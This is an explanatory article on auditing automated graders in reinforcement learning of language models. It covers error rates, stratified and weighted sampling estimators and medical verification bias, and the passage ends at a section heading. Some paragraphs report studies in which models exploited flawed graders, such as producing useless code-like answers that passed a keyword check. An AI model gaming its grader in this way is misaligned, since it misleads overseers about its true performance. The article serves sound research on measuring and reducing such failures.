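# Auditing automated graders by sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately

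## What does an audit of a grader measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For large language models, the score often comes from an automated grader, a program or second model that accepts or rejects each output (most of the research literature calls it a "verifier"). Graders make mistakes, and an audit estimates how many. People decide for themselves which outputs in a sample are correct, then compare their answers with the grader's verdicts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit in which an author with graduate-level training judged 177 outputs, 101 that the grader had accepted and 76 that it had rejected.

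Human judgement is slow and costly, so an audit usually covers a tiny share of the outputs, and the choice of which ones to check matters a lot. When a grader accepts only 3% of outputs, or 97%, sampling at random from all of them is a poor choice. To see why, we need to be clear about what the audit is meant to estimate, because a grader has several error rates, and they can differ widely on the same data.

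### What wrong verdicts do to training

OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a training loop that samples several answers to each prompt, has the grader score them, adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the usual calculation. The grader gives each output in a group a reward of 1 for accepted or 0 for rejected. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

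Suppose a group has eight outputs and the grader accepts two. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted output gets a value of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The update makes the two accepted outputs more likely and the other six less likely. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

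This calculation does not take into account whether an output is actually correct. A wrong acceptance pushes the model towards an incorrect output, and a wrong rejection pushes it away from a correct one, unless that was the only output the grader should have accepted, in which case the prompt provides no training signal.

Rejecting correct answers harms training differently from accepting incorrect ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of each kind in an exact grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader rejected correct answers in one common format, the model stopped using that format and ended up about as good as with a clean grader, but took longer to get there. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, the share of incorrect outputs it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.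 When the grader accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write useless code-like answers, and its true performance fell to almost nothing.

But wrong rejections also do harm. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on hard mathematics problems with a rule-based grader. At one point, the grader found no correct output for half of the prompts. When language models rechecked the same outputs, that share fell to 35%. The model could have learned from the other 15% of prompts but didn't.

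Some evidence suggests that an audit can warn of trouble before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can compute an explanation's true quality exactly. They used deliberately flawed graders that gave scores instead of a yes or no. Under a grader that overrated padded explanations, the grader's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random noise in the grader only weakened learning. Before training, they had compared each grader's scores with the true ones. The direction of the grader's errors and how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, together with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. The amount of damage did not replicate across their setups, so these checks can warn of a failure but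 not reliably predict how severe it will be.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that trainers cannot, in general, detect wrong acceptances from training logs alone. The proof compares two worlds with the same model, prompts and grader. In one, every output the grader accepts is correct; in the other, some are wrong. The grader returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so training runs the same way and leaves the same logs. Telling the worlds apart therefore requires outside information about correctness, such as human labels. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects a correct output, so under that assumption only accepted outputs need auditing. Real graders do reject correct outputs, so their rejected outputs need checking too.

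### Four cells and four rates

An output's gold label is a trusted judgement, usually a person's, of whether the output is correct. Comparing the grader's verdicts with the gold labels sorts all outputs into four cells. The grader accepts N1 outputs and rejects N0. A share p of the accepted outputs and a share q of the rejected outputs are correct.

| Verdict | Gold label: correct | Gold label: incorrect | Total |
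|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | right acceptances: N1·p | wrong acceptances: N1(1 − p) | N1 |
| Rejected | wrong rejections: N0·q | right rejections: N0(1 − q) | N0 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- Precision is p, the share of accepted outputs that are correct.
- The false omission rate is q, the share of rejected outputs that are correct.
- Recall is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts. One minus recall is the false-negative rate, and medical writers call recall "sensitivity".
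- The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts.

Precision and the false omission rate are calculated within a row, and measure how often outputs with a given verdict are correct. Recall and the false-positive rate are calculated within a column, and measure how often correct and incorrect outputs, respectively, are accepted. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse in conversation ("the grader is wrong 2% of the time"), and they can differ greatly because the same few mistakes can be a small fraction of a row with many outputs and a large fraction of a column with few.

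Which outputs belong in the "correct" column depends partly on how the auditor defines correctness. A right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a wrong acceptance if the aim is valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but not if the aim is only the right answer. Changing the definition moves outputs between columns and can change all four rates even though the grader hasn't changed. An auditor needs to settle the definition before labelling starts.

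### From rows to columns

An auditor can easily estimate a grader's precision, p, by labeling n1 randomly chosen accepted outputs and calculating the share that are correct. Doing the same with n0 randomly chosen rejected outputs gives an estimate of q, the share of rejected outputs that are correct. Neither calculation uses the total number of accepted or rejected outputs.

Recall is harder. It is a share of the correct outputs, and nobody can draw a sample from the correct outputs, because finding out which ones they are is the whole point of labelling. What the auditor does have is the grader's log, which sorts every output by verdict at no extra cost. So the columns have to come from the rows. Among the accepted outputs N1·p are correct, among the rejected ones N0·q are correct, and together these make up all the correct outputs there are:

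recall = N1·p / (N1·p + N0·q)

The same step with the incorrect outputs gives

false-positive rate = N1(1 − p) / (N1(1 − p) + N0(1 − q))

Both formulas need the labels from both piles, plus N1 and N0. Only the ratio of N1 to N0 matters, so the pass rate (the share of all outputs that the grader accepts) can replace the counts.

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests, because most patients with a normal result never get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, apply a standard correction by Begg and Greenes to a made-up case. For recall, this correction is the formula above. In their example, a clinic scans 500 patients for cancer, and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have disease. Of the 400 patients with normal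 scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have disease.

Doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal scans. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the scan catches only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The same correction lowers the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%. An auditor who labels accepted and rejected outputs at different rates, then pools them without this correction, gets similarly biased estimates.

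### A grader that accepts little and a grader that accepts nearly everything

Examples A and B are invented populations of 100,000 outputs each. In example A, the tasks are very hard for the model and the grader accepts 3% of outputs. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which whole groups of outputs on hard prompts stay incorrect for many consecutive training steps. Example B comes late in training, when the model gets most tasks right and the grader accepts 97% of outputs. *Composition-RL* (2026) documents this trend, showing that the share of prompts on which every output passes grows as the model improves.

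| | Example A (hard tasks) | Example B (late training) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, N1 | 3,000 | 97,000 |
| Accepted and correct | 2,700 | 95,060 |
| Accepted and incorrect | 300 | 1,940 |
| Rejected, N0 | 97,000 | 3,000 |
| Rejected and correct | 970 | 600 |
| Rejected and incorrect | 96,030 | 2,400 |
| Precision, p | 90% | 98% |
| False omission rate, q | 1% | 20% |
| Recall | 73.6% | 99.4% |
| False-positive rate | 0.31% | 44.7% |

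The grader wrongly rejects 970 correct outputs in A. These are only 1% of the outputs it rejects, but they are 26.4% of A's 3,670 correct outputs, and they are lost on tasks where correct outputs are scarce.

B is the more misleading case, because its grader has a precision of 98% but accepts 1,940 of the 4,340 incorrect outputs, almost half. The grader's precision is high mainly because the model is good. In B, 95.7% of all outputs are correct, so a grader that accepted everything would have a precision of 95.7%. If B's grader were applied to A's outputs with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would accept about 3,650 correct outputs and 43,060 incorrect ones, a precision of under 8%.

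In practice, recall and the false-positive rate would probably not stay constant as they do in that thought experiment. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems mainly lower a model grader's recall, with no consistent effect on how well it catches wrong answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that the recall of rule-based mathematics graders falls as the model writing the answers gets stronger. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the false-positive rate changed during a single run because the model learned which wrong answers would pass. All four rates depend on both the grader and the outputs it grades, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

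For training, the gap between recall and the false-positive rate is arguably the first thing to look at. A correct output earns the reward with a probability equal to the recall, and an incorrect one with a probability equal to the false-positive rate, so the gap is the average extra reward for being correct. Statisticians call it Youden's index, J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between correct and incorrect kinds of output. In this model, the share x of incorrect outputs changes at a rate proportional to −J·x²(1 − x)²/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors are positive, so the incorrect share shrinks when J is above zero, grows when J is below zero, and has no tendency either way when J is zero. The paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary at zero.

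By this measure, A's grader gives a clearer signal (J = 0.73) than B's (J = 0.55), although B's has higher precision. An auditor who reported only precision would wrongly rank B's grader above A's.

J is based on a model in which errors are random given correctness, so it doesn't account for a policy that learns to trigger wrong acceptances. Even when errors are random, the mix seems to matter. Gupta and Joshi note that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, at the same J of 0.3, training ended at 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and at 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi also list whether practitioners should favour precision or J as an open disagreement. An audit that estimates p and q separately and keeps N1 and N0 allows either choice.

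The conversion formulas respond very unevenly to errors in p and q. A has about 32 rejected outputs for every accepted one, so its recall depends heavily on the false omission rate. Raising that rate from 1% to 2% would lower recall from 73.6% to 58.2%, whereas lowering precision from 90% to 80% would lower recall only to 71.2%. In B, the false-positive rate is more sensitive to precision. It would be 54.8% at 97% precision and 28.8% at 99%, while halving the false omission rate to 10% would change it by only three points. In both cases, the result depends mainly on the small error rate in the larger group of outputs, which a few hundred labels spread uniformly over all outputs can only estimate roughly.

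## Why does a uniform random audit estimate these rates badly when pass rates are skewed?

Suppose an auditor can label 500 outputs and draws them at random from all 100,000. In example A the grader accepts 3% of outputs, so the sample will contain about 15 accepted outputs and 485 rejected ones. At 90% precision and a false omission rate of 1%, the auditor can expect to find 1.5 wrong acceptances and about 5 wrong rejections. The auditor therefore has only six or seven mistakes to learn from, and the other 493 or so labels confirm correct verdicts.

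### Precision suffers because the sample holds few accepted outputs

The standard error of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the truth over repeated samples. For precision it is

standard error of precision = √(p(1 − p)/n1)

With p = 0.9 and n1 = 15, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points. The total of 500 doesn't appear in the formula, because the 485 rejected outputs contain no information about precision. To get 250 accepted outputs by uniform sampling, the auditor would have to label more than 8,300 outputs.

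Fifteen is only the average, and chance will usually put the number of accepted outputs between 8 and 22. The standard error is 10.6 points with 8 accepted outputs and 6.4 with 22. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports an audit of an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The audit took 48 responses from each of six prompt conditions and used another language model's labels as the reference. In one condition the scorer flagged only 8 of the 48 responses, the low end of the range above. Seven of those flags were right, giving a precision of 87.5% with a 95% interval from 53% to 98%. In another condition, with the same labelling effort, the scorer flagged 29 of 48 and was right about 28, and the interval ran from 83% to 99%.

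With counts this small, the formula becomes unreliable. About one in five audits with 15 accepted outputs will find no wrong acceptances. Their estimated precision is then 100%, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested intervals based on such standard errors on simulated evaluations and found them too narrow even at 100 data points, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. For 15 correct out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

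*Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that the normal approximation needs at least 5 or 10 outputs in each of the four cells. The uniform audit of A has too few in two of them. So the standard errors here are good for comparing sampling plans, but an auditor shouldn't report them as they are.

### Recall suffers because correct outputs are rare among the rejected

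Recall depends on both p and q, so its standard error takes a little more work. It is easiest to start from the odds of recall, meaning the correct outputs that the grader accepts divided by the correct outputs that it rejects. In A these odds are 2,700/970, or about 2.8. In general they are N1·p/(N0·q), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of recall = log(N1/N0) + log p − log q

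The auditor knows N1 and N0 exactly, so all the uncertainty is in log p and log q. The delta method, for which *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) is a tutorial, approximates the variance of a function of an estimate by multiplying the estimate's variance by the square of the function's slope. The slope of log p is 1/p. The variance of p is p(1 − p)/n1, so the variance of log p is (1 − p)/(n1·p). The same step works for q, and because the two sets of labels are independent, the variances add:

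variance of the log-odds of recall = (1 − p)/(n1·p) + (1 − q)/(n0·q)

The standard error of recall, R, is the square root of the variance of its log-odds multiplied by R(1 − R), the slope of recall against its log-odds. In A, the accepted outputs contribute 0.007 to the variance and the rejected outputs contribute 0.204. The square root of the sum is 0.46 and R(1 − R) is 0.194, so the standard error of recall is 8.9 points. Shang and colleagues generally prefer to build the interval on the log scale and then convert its endpoints. With this method, an audit whose estimates exactly matched A's true rates would give a recall of 73.6% with a 95% interval from 53% to 87%.

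Almost all of that variance comes from the 485 rejected outputs, because the auditor expects to find only about 5 wrong rejections among them. That expected number is n0·q, and when q is small, the rejected outputs contribute about 1/(n0·q) to the variance. Each wrong rejection in the sample stands for 200 in the population, so an auditor who finds three instead of five will estimate recall at 82% instead of 73%, and one who finds eight will estimate 63%.

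More labels on accepted outputs would barely improve the recall estimate. Even if the auditor knew A's precision perfectly, the standard error of recall would fall only from 8.9 points to 8.8. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) analyses a medical audit design in which reviewers check every patient whom an algorithm flags and only a random sample of the others. Precision then has no sampling error, so all the sampling uncertainty about recall comes from the unflagged patients.

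Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) make the same distinction in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, a study of how social media platforms could meet an EU reporting duty. They call precision statistically simple to estimate and focus mostly on recall. They measure the uncertainty in a rare error rate relative to the rate itself. In A's uniform audit, the false omission rate is 1% and its standard error is 0.45 points, nearly half the rate itself. By their calculation, estimating a 1% rate to within a fifth of its size, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 random labels. A rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as many.

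The figure of 8.9 points assumes that the auditor uses the grader's log. An auditor who ignored N1 and N0 could take the roughly 18 correct outputs in the sample and calculate the share that the grader had accepted. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the variance of that estimate as R(1 − R)/(nε), where n is the number of labels and ε is the share of all outputs that are correct. For A, this implies a standard error of 10.3 points. Using the known totals removes the error caused by chance variation in how many accepted outputs the sample contains, and it requires no extra labels.

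### An equal split helps one rate and hurts the other

Labeling 250 accepted and 250 rejected outputs addresses the shortage of accepted outputs in the sample. In A, this cuts the standard error of precision from 7.7 points to 1.9 but raises the standard error of recall from 8.9 points to 12.2. The error in recall grows because the auditor labels about half as many rejected outputs as before and can expect to find only 2.5 wrong rejections, each representing 388 in the full set.

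About 8% of such audits would find no wrong rejections and report a recall of 100%. Another 20% would find exactly one and report about 87%. So more than a quarter of these audits would overstate A's recall by at least 13 points.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a similar case in document search. A search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it leaves behind. If an auditor labels 100 documents from each group, the average recall estimate is 31%, although the true recall is 25%, because finding too few misses in the sample raises the estimate more than finding too many lowers it. Webber also notes that people who audit their own system can make a perfect score more likely by labelling fewer documents, which gives them an incentive to do so unless they must also report an interval. The interval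 can be wrong too. In a 2009 evaluation of legal document search, the normal approximation puts the upper limit of one team's recall at 107%.

For recall in A, the uniform sample's division of labels between accepted and rejected outputs is already very close to the best possible. Its estimate is weak because correct outputs are hard to find among the rejected ones, and a different division wouldn't make them easier to find.

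### Late in training, the roles reverse

In example B the grader accepts 97% of outputs, so a uniform audit contains 485 accepted outputs and 15 rejected ones. The auditor estimates precision to within 0.6 points, but the estimate of the false omission rate comes from only 15 outputs and has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/15), or 10.3 points. Although the true rate is 20%, an audit could easily find one or five correct outputs among the 15 and report 7% or 33%.

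For the false-positive rate, F, the derivation is the same as for recall with incorrect outputs in place of correct ones:

variance of the log-odds of the false-positive rate = p/(n1(1 − p)) + q/(n0(1 − q))

Taking the square root and multiplying by F(1 − F) gives a standard error of 8.5 points in B. The 15 rejected outputs account for only about a seventh of the variance. The rest comes from the accepted outputs, because only about 10 of the 485 are wrong acceptances. Splitting the sample equally between accepted and rejected outputs would greatly improve the estimate of the false omission rate, but it would halve the number of wrong acceptances to about 5 and raise this standard error to 11.0 points.

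The table gives the standard errors for both examples in percentage points. The formulas treat the population as very large. Correcting for its actual size would change little. In example A, the largest change would be to the standard error for precision under the equal split, which would fall from 1.9 to 1.8.

| | A: true rate | A: uniform (15 accepted, 485 rejected) | A: equal (250 of each) | B: true rate | B: uniform (485 accepted, 15 rejected) | B: equal (250 of each) |
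|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 7.7 | 1.9 | 98% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| False omission rate | 1% | 0.45 | 0.63 | 20% | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Recall | 73.6% | 8.9 | 12.2 | 99.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| False-positive rate | 0.31% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 44.7% | 8.5 | 11.0 |

The uniform audit estimates B's recall at 99.4%, give or take 0.3 points. The same 15 outputs give an estimate of 600 wrong rejections, with a standard error of about 310. Recall is estimated more precisely because its standard error contains the factor 1 − R, which is tiny when recall R is close to 100%, so even a large relative error in the number of wrong rejections hardly changes recall. The false-negative rate is 0.6%, give or take the same 0.3 points, which is half its size. That uncertainty is negligible if the auditor only wants the gap between recall and the false-positive rate (Youden's J), but whether there are 300 wrongly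 rejected outputs or 900 matters a good deal when deciding if recovering them is worth the effort.

The errors in J are large enough to misrank graders. Two uniform audits of 500 labels each would rank B's grader (J = 0.55) above A's (J = 0.73) about one time in fifteen. If each audit split its labels equally between accepted and rejected outputs, this would happen about one time in eight.

### When a uniform sample is good enough

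A pass rate near the middle removes most of the difficulty. If A kept its precision of 90% and its false omission rate of 1% but accepted half of all outputs, a uniform audit would contain about 250 of each verdict, and precision would have a standard error of 1.9 points. The auditor would still expect to find only 2.5 wrong rejections, but these would make up about 1% of the correct outputs instead of 26%, so recall would be 98.9% with a standard error of 0.7 points. Rare wrong rejections make the recall estimate much less precise only when rejected outputs greatly outnumber accepted ones. Among the Yahoo Mail classifiers that Shang and colleagues monitored, one that accepted about 31% of emails needed no extra sampling of accepted emails.

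A uniform audit has this problem only when the errors are also rare, and sometimes they aren't. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers audited by Xu and colleagues were correct. At that rate, 485 rejected outputs would contain about 187 wrong rejections, which is plenty for an estimate.

Uniform sampling also works well when the only target is overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In A it estimates accuracy at 98.7% with a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the equal split. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026) found a wider gap when they simulated audits of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when they took equal numbers from each group, 2.46 when they took labels in proportion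 to group size, which is roughly what a uniform sample does, and 2.41 with the best possible division.

Overall accuracy is easy to estimate because it depends mostly on the common verdicts, but this also makes it a poor measure of a grader when pass rates are skewed. A grader that rejected every output in A would be 96.3% accurate. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

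## How do weights turn an uneven sample into correct estimates?

In example A, the auditor labels 250 accepted outputs and 250 rejected ones, and on average finds 225 correct outputs among the accepted and 2.5 among the rejected. The true recall is 73.6%, but pooling all 500 labels and calculating recall directly gives 225 out of 227.5, or 98.9%.

The false-positive rate is also wrong, at 9.2% instead of 0.31%. In example B, the same split gives 245 correct outputs among the accepted and 50 among the rejected. Pooling them gives a recall of 83.1% instead of 99.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.4% instead of 44.7%. The last error is probably the most harmful of the four, because a grader that accepts almost half of all incorrect outputs would appear to reject nearly all of them.

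The size of the error depends only on the two sampling rates. In A the auditor labels one accepted output in 12 but only one rejected output in 388, so accepted outputs are overrepresented by a factor of about 32. Pooling the labels multiplies the odds of both recall and the false-positive rate by that factor. The odds of recall rise from 2.8 to 90, which corresponds to a recall of 98.9%. In B, pooling divides both odds by 32. Extra labels don't help if the two rates keep the same ratio, so an audit of 5,000 outputs would converge on the same wrong figures. Precision and the false omission rate are unaffected because each uses labels from only one group.

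If an audit pooled its labels but reports its sampling rates, a reader can recover the correct recall by dividing the pooled odds by the ratio of those rates.

### Scaling up each group before adding

The remedy, as in the recall formula given earlier, is to scale each group's sample up to the whole group before adding the groups together:

estimated number of correct outputs = N1·p + N0·q, with p and q estimated from the labels

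Statisticians call the groups strata and this formula the stratified estimator. For A, it gives 3,670 correct outputs on average, which leads to the correct recall of 73.6%. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, use the same estimator for overall accuracy. They multiply the share of correct verdicts in each group by the group's share of the population and add the results. For A, this gives 0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 99% = 98.7%, whereas pooling equal-sized samples from the two groups without weights would give 94.5%.

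The weighted estimate can be correct even if the grader is inaccurate. Wei and colleagues note that when a classifier sorts social media posts into strata, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people label each sampled post.

Equivalently, the formula gives each label a weight equal to the number of outputs it represents. In A, the weights are 12 for an accepted output and 388 for a rejected one. Recall depends only on their ratio, so Shang and colleagues leave the accepted outputs unweighted and multiply the wrong rejections in the sample by the ratio of the sampling rates. That gives 225/(225 + 32.3 × 2.5), which is again 73.6%.

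An auditor has to weight the counts before dividing them. Suppose the auditor instead calculated recall in each group and then averaged the two figures by group size. Recall is 100% among accepted outputs, since the grader accepted every correct one, and zero among rejected outputs. The weighted average is 3%, which is just A's pass rate.

Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, tested a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in the Reserve Bank of Australia's notes of meetings with firms. Only 7% of paragraphs scored above the cut-off, so they labelled equal numbers from ten bands of the model's score and reweighted the results. The formula they print averages the bands' F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall), which is the mistake just described, but their simulation suggests that the actual calculation was sound.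 Across 1,000 simulated audits of 600 paragraphs each, the reweighted recall averaged 95.1% against a true value of 95.0%, and it varied less than recall estimated from random samples of the same size.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A more general formula doesn't need groups at all. Let y be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let π be the output's inclusion probability, the chance that the auditor's sampling plan picks it. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general method for samples with unequal probabilities. It divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability:

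estimated total = sum of y/π over the audited outputs

An output with a 1-in-388 chance of selection therefore counts as 388 outputs.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the plan could produce equals the true total. Kim (2024), in *Statistics in Survey Sampling*, gives a short proof:

1. For every output in the population, let I be 1 if the sample contains it and 0 if not. Outputs outside the sample contribute nothing, so the estimate equals the sum of I·y/π over the whole population.
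2. The labels and the inclusion probabilities are fixed numbers. Only I varies from sample to sample, and its average is π.
3. Each output therefore contributes π·y/π = y on average, and the contributions add up to the true total.

The proof requires every π to be known and above zero, but the outputs do not have to be independent or similar to one another.

Kim also gives an example with four farms whose crop yields are 1, 3, 5 and 15, a total of 24. A surveyor always visits the largest farm and picks one of the other three at random, so the largest has an inclusion probability of 1 and the others 1/3 each. The possible estimates are 3 × 1 + 15 = 18, 3 × 3 + 15 = 24 and 3 × 5 + 15 = 30, which average 24. If the surveyor picked any two farms with equal probability, the average would still be 24, but single estimates would range from 8 to 40. Uneven sampling can therefore improve an estimate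 considerably, as long as the weights match the inclusion probabilities.

In a two-group audit, the new formula is equivalent to the stratified estimator. If the auditor draws n1 of the N1 accepted outputs at random, each is included with probability π = n1/N1. Dividing by π multiplies the number of correct outputs in the sample by N1/n1, which is the same as multiplying their share of the sample by N1. The same applies to the rejected outputs. The auditor needs the new formula when probabilities vary within a group, for example when sampling outputs in proportion to a score.

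An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single audit. A's 250 rejected outputs might contain zero, one, two or three wrong rejections, for an estimated total of 0, 388, 776 or 1,164. No single audit can produce the true number, 970, which is the average of the estimates over all possible samples.

### Recall is a ratio, so a small bias remains

The recall estimate is the estimated number of correct accepted outputs divided by the estimated number of all correct outputs. This ratio is biased even though both estimates are unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In A, the recall estimate is too high on average, for the same reason as in Webber's document search.

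Kim derives a limit on this upward bias. The bias of such a ratio can't exceed the ratio's standard error multiplied by the denominator's relative standard error, which is its standard error divided by its true value. With the equal split in A, the denominator is 3,670 with a standard error of about 610, or 17% of its value. Recall has a standard error of 12.2 points, so its bias can be at most about 2 points. Averaging recall over every possible number of wrong rejections in the sample gives 75.5%, so the actual bias is close to that limit.

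The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, but the standard error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. With 1,000 labels in each group, the bias would be about half a point and the standard error about 6 points. This estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Pooled recall isn't consistent, because adding labels doesn't remove its 25-point error.

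### When to normalise the weights

So far the auditor has fixed the number of labels in each group beforehand. When outputs arrive in a stream, it can be simpler to give each one an independent chance of selection, say 1 in 12 if the grader accepted it and 1 in 388 if the grader rejected it. The Horvitz–Thompson formula still works, but the sample size varies by chance, and the weights no longer add up exactly to the number of outputs in the population.

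The Hájek estimator deals with this by rescaling the weights so that they sum to one, which gives an estimate of a share:

estimated share = (sum of y/π) / (sum of 1/π)

Multiplying the share by the population size gives an estimated total. Like recall, this estimate is a ratio with a small bias, but it can be far more precise than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025) cites a 1992 textbook by Särndal and colleagues for three cases in which the ratio is usually the better choice: the values vary little, the sample size is random, or the inclusion probabilities have a weak or negative correlation with the values.

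The table compares the methods' standard errors for the estimated number of correct outputs on A and B, using Kim's variance formulas for independent selection. The selection chances are 1 in 12 and 1 in 388 for A, as above, and reversed for B, so each audit averages 250 labels per group.

| | A (3,670 correct) | B (95,660 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 636 | 6,066 |
| Hájek, one scale for all weights | 653 | 883 |
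| Separate scale for each group, using N1 and N0 | 612 | 861 |

In B the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimate is almost useless. Nearly every output is correct, so the number of correct outputs in the sample, and therefore the estimate, rises and falls with the sample size. In nearly a quarter of audits, the estimate would exceed 100,000 correct outputs in a population of 100,000. The Hájek form divides out that variation.

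A is the opposite case. Most of its outputs are incorrect and add nothing to the sum, so having a few more or fewer of them in the sample hardly matters. The auditor also samples most heavily among the accepted outputs, where most of the correct ones are. This positive correlation between sampling rate and correctness makes the Hájek form slightly worse than the plain one, even though the sample size is random. The three cases are therefore rules of thumb, and no single one is decisive.

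The method in the last row of the table performs best in both examples and requires no extra labeling. The grader's log gives N1 and N0 exactly, so the auditor can set each group's weight to the group's true size divided by the number of labels obtained from it. If A's sample happens to include 260 accepted outputs, weights of 12 would imply 3,120 accepted outputs in the population. The log shows 3,000, so the weight should be 3,000/260, or about 11.5. Lehtonen and Veijanen (2009) likewise expect better results from a Hájek-type estimator when the size of a group is known.

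The choice between the first two rows doesn't affect the recall estimate, because rescaling all the weights by the same number changes the numerator and denominator equally. Only scaling the weights for accepted and rejected outputs separately changes the estimate. All three methods agree when the auditor fixes the number of labels per group in advance. In A's equal split, the weights sum to 250 × 12 + 250 × 388 = 100,000, and checking that sum is a quick way to catch a mistake in the weights.

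### Reweighting a uniform sample afterwards

An auditor who has already labelled a uniform sample can still use N1 and N0 to correct the weights. Suppose 500 random labels in A cover 10 accepted outputs, 9 of them correct, and 490 rejected outputs, 5 of them correct. Equal weights of 200 would give 2,800 correct outputs and a recall of 9/14, or 64%. But accepted outputs make up only 2% of the sample, compared with 3% of all outputs. Weighting each accepted output by 300 and each rejected output by 198 gives about 3,690 correct outputs and a recall of 73%.

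This method is called post-stratification because the auditor sorts the outputs into strata after drawing the sample. Kim shows that for large samples it is about as precise as a stratified sample with labels in proportion to group size. In A it lowers the standard error of the estimated number of correct outputs from about 840 to about 500. Without it, the auditor would need about 1,400 labels instead of 500 to reach the same standard error.

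Post-stratification can't add labels to the sample, so A's precision would still depend on about 15 accepted outputs. If the grader accepted only 0.3% of outputs, more than a fifth of uniform audits with 500 labels would contain no accepted outputs to weight.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call the pooling error verification bias. As the earlier clinic example showed, it overstates a test's recall. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published the correction used in that example. According to Cronin and Vickers, a review of diagnostic studies published between 1978 and 1993 found such a correction in 51 of 112 studies.

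*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the correction as filling in missing results. For each test result, the researcher applies the disease rate among examined patients to the unexamined ones. In the clinic example, among patients who had no biopsy, this adds about 17 cancers for the 25 with abnormal scans and 45 for the 360 with normal scans. Weighting gives the same totals by dividing the confirmed cancers in each group by that group's biopsy rate.

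Medical studies also show how unstable a properly weighted estimate can be. Cronin and Vickers discuss a 2004 study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study found no missed cases, so it reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive examination. They measured how well the test separated sick patients from healthy ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected score averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750, but the middle 95% of results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860.

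### What the weights assume

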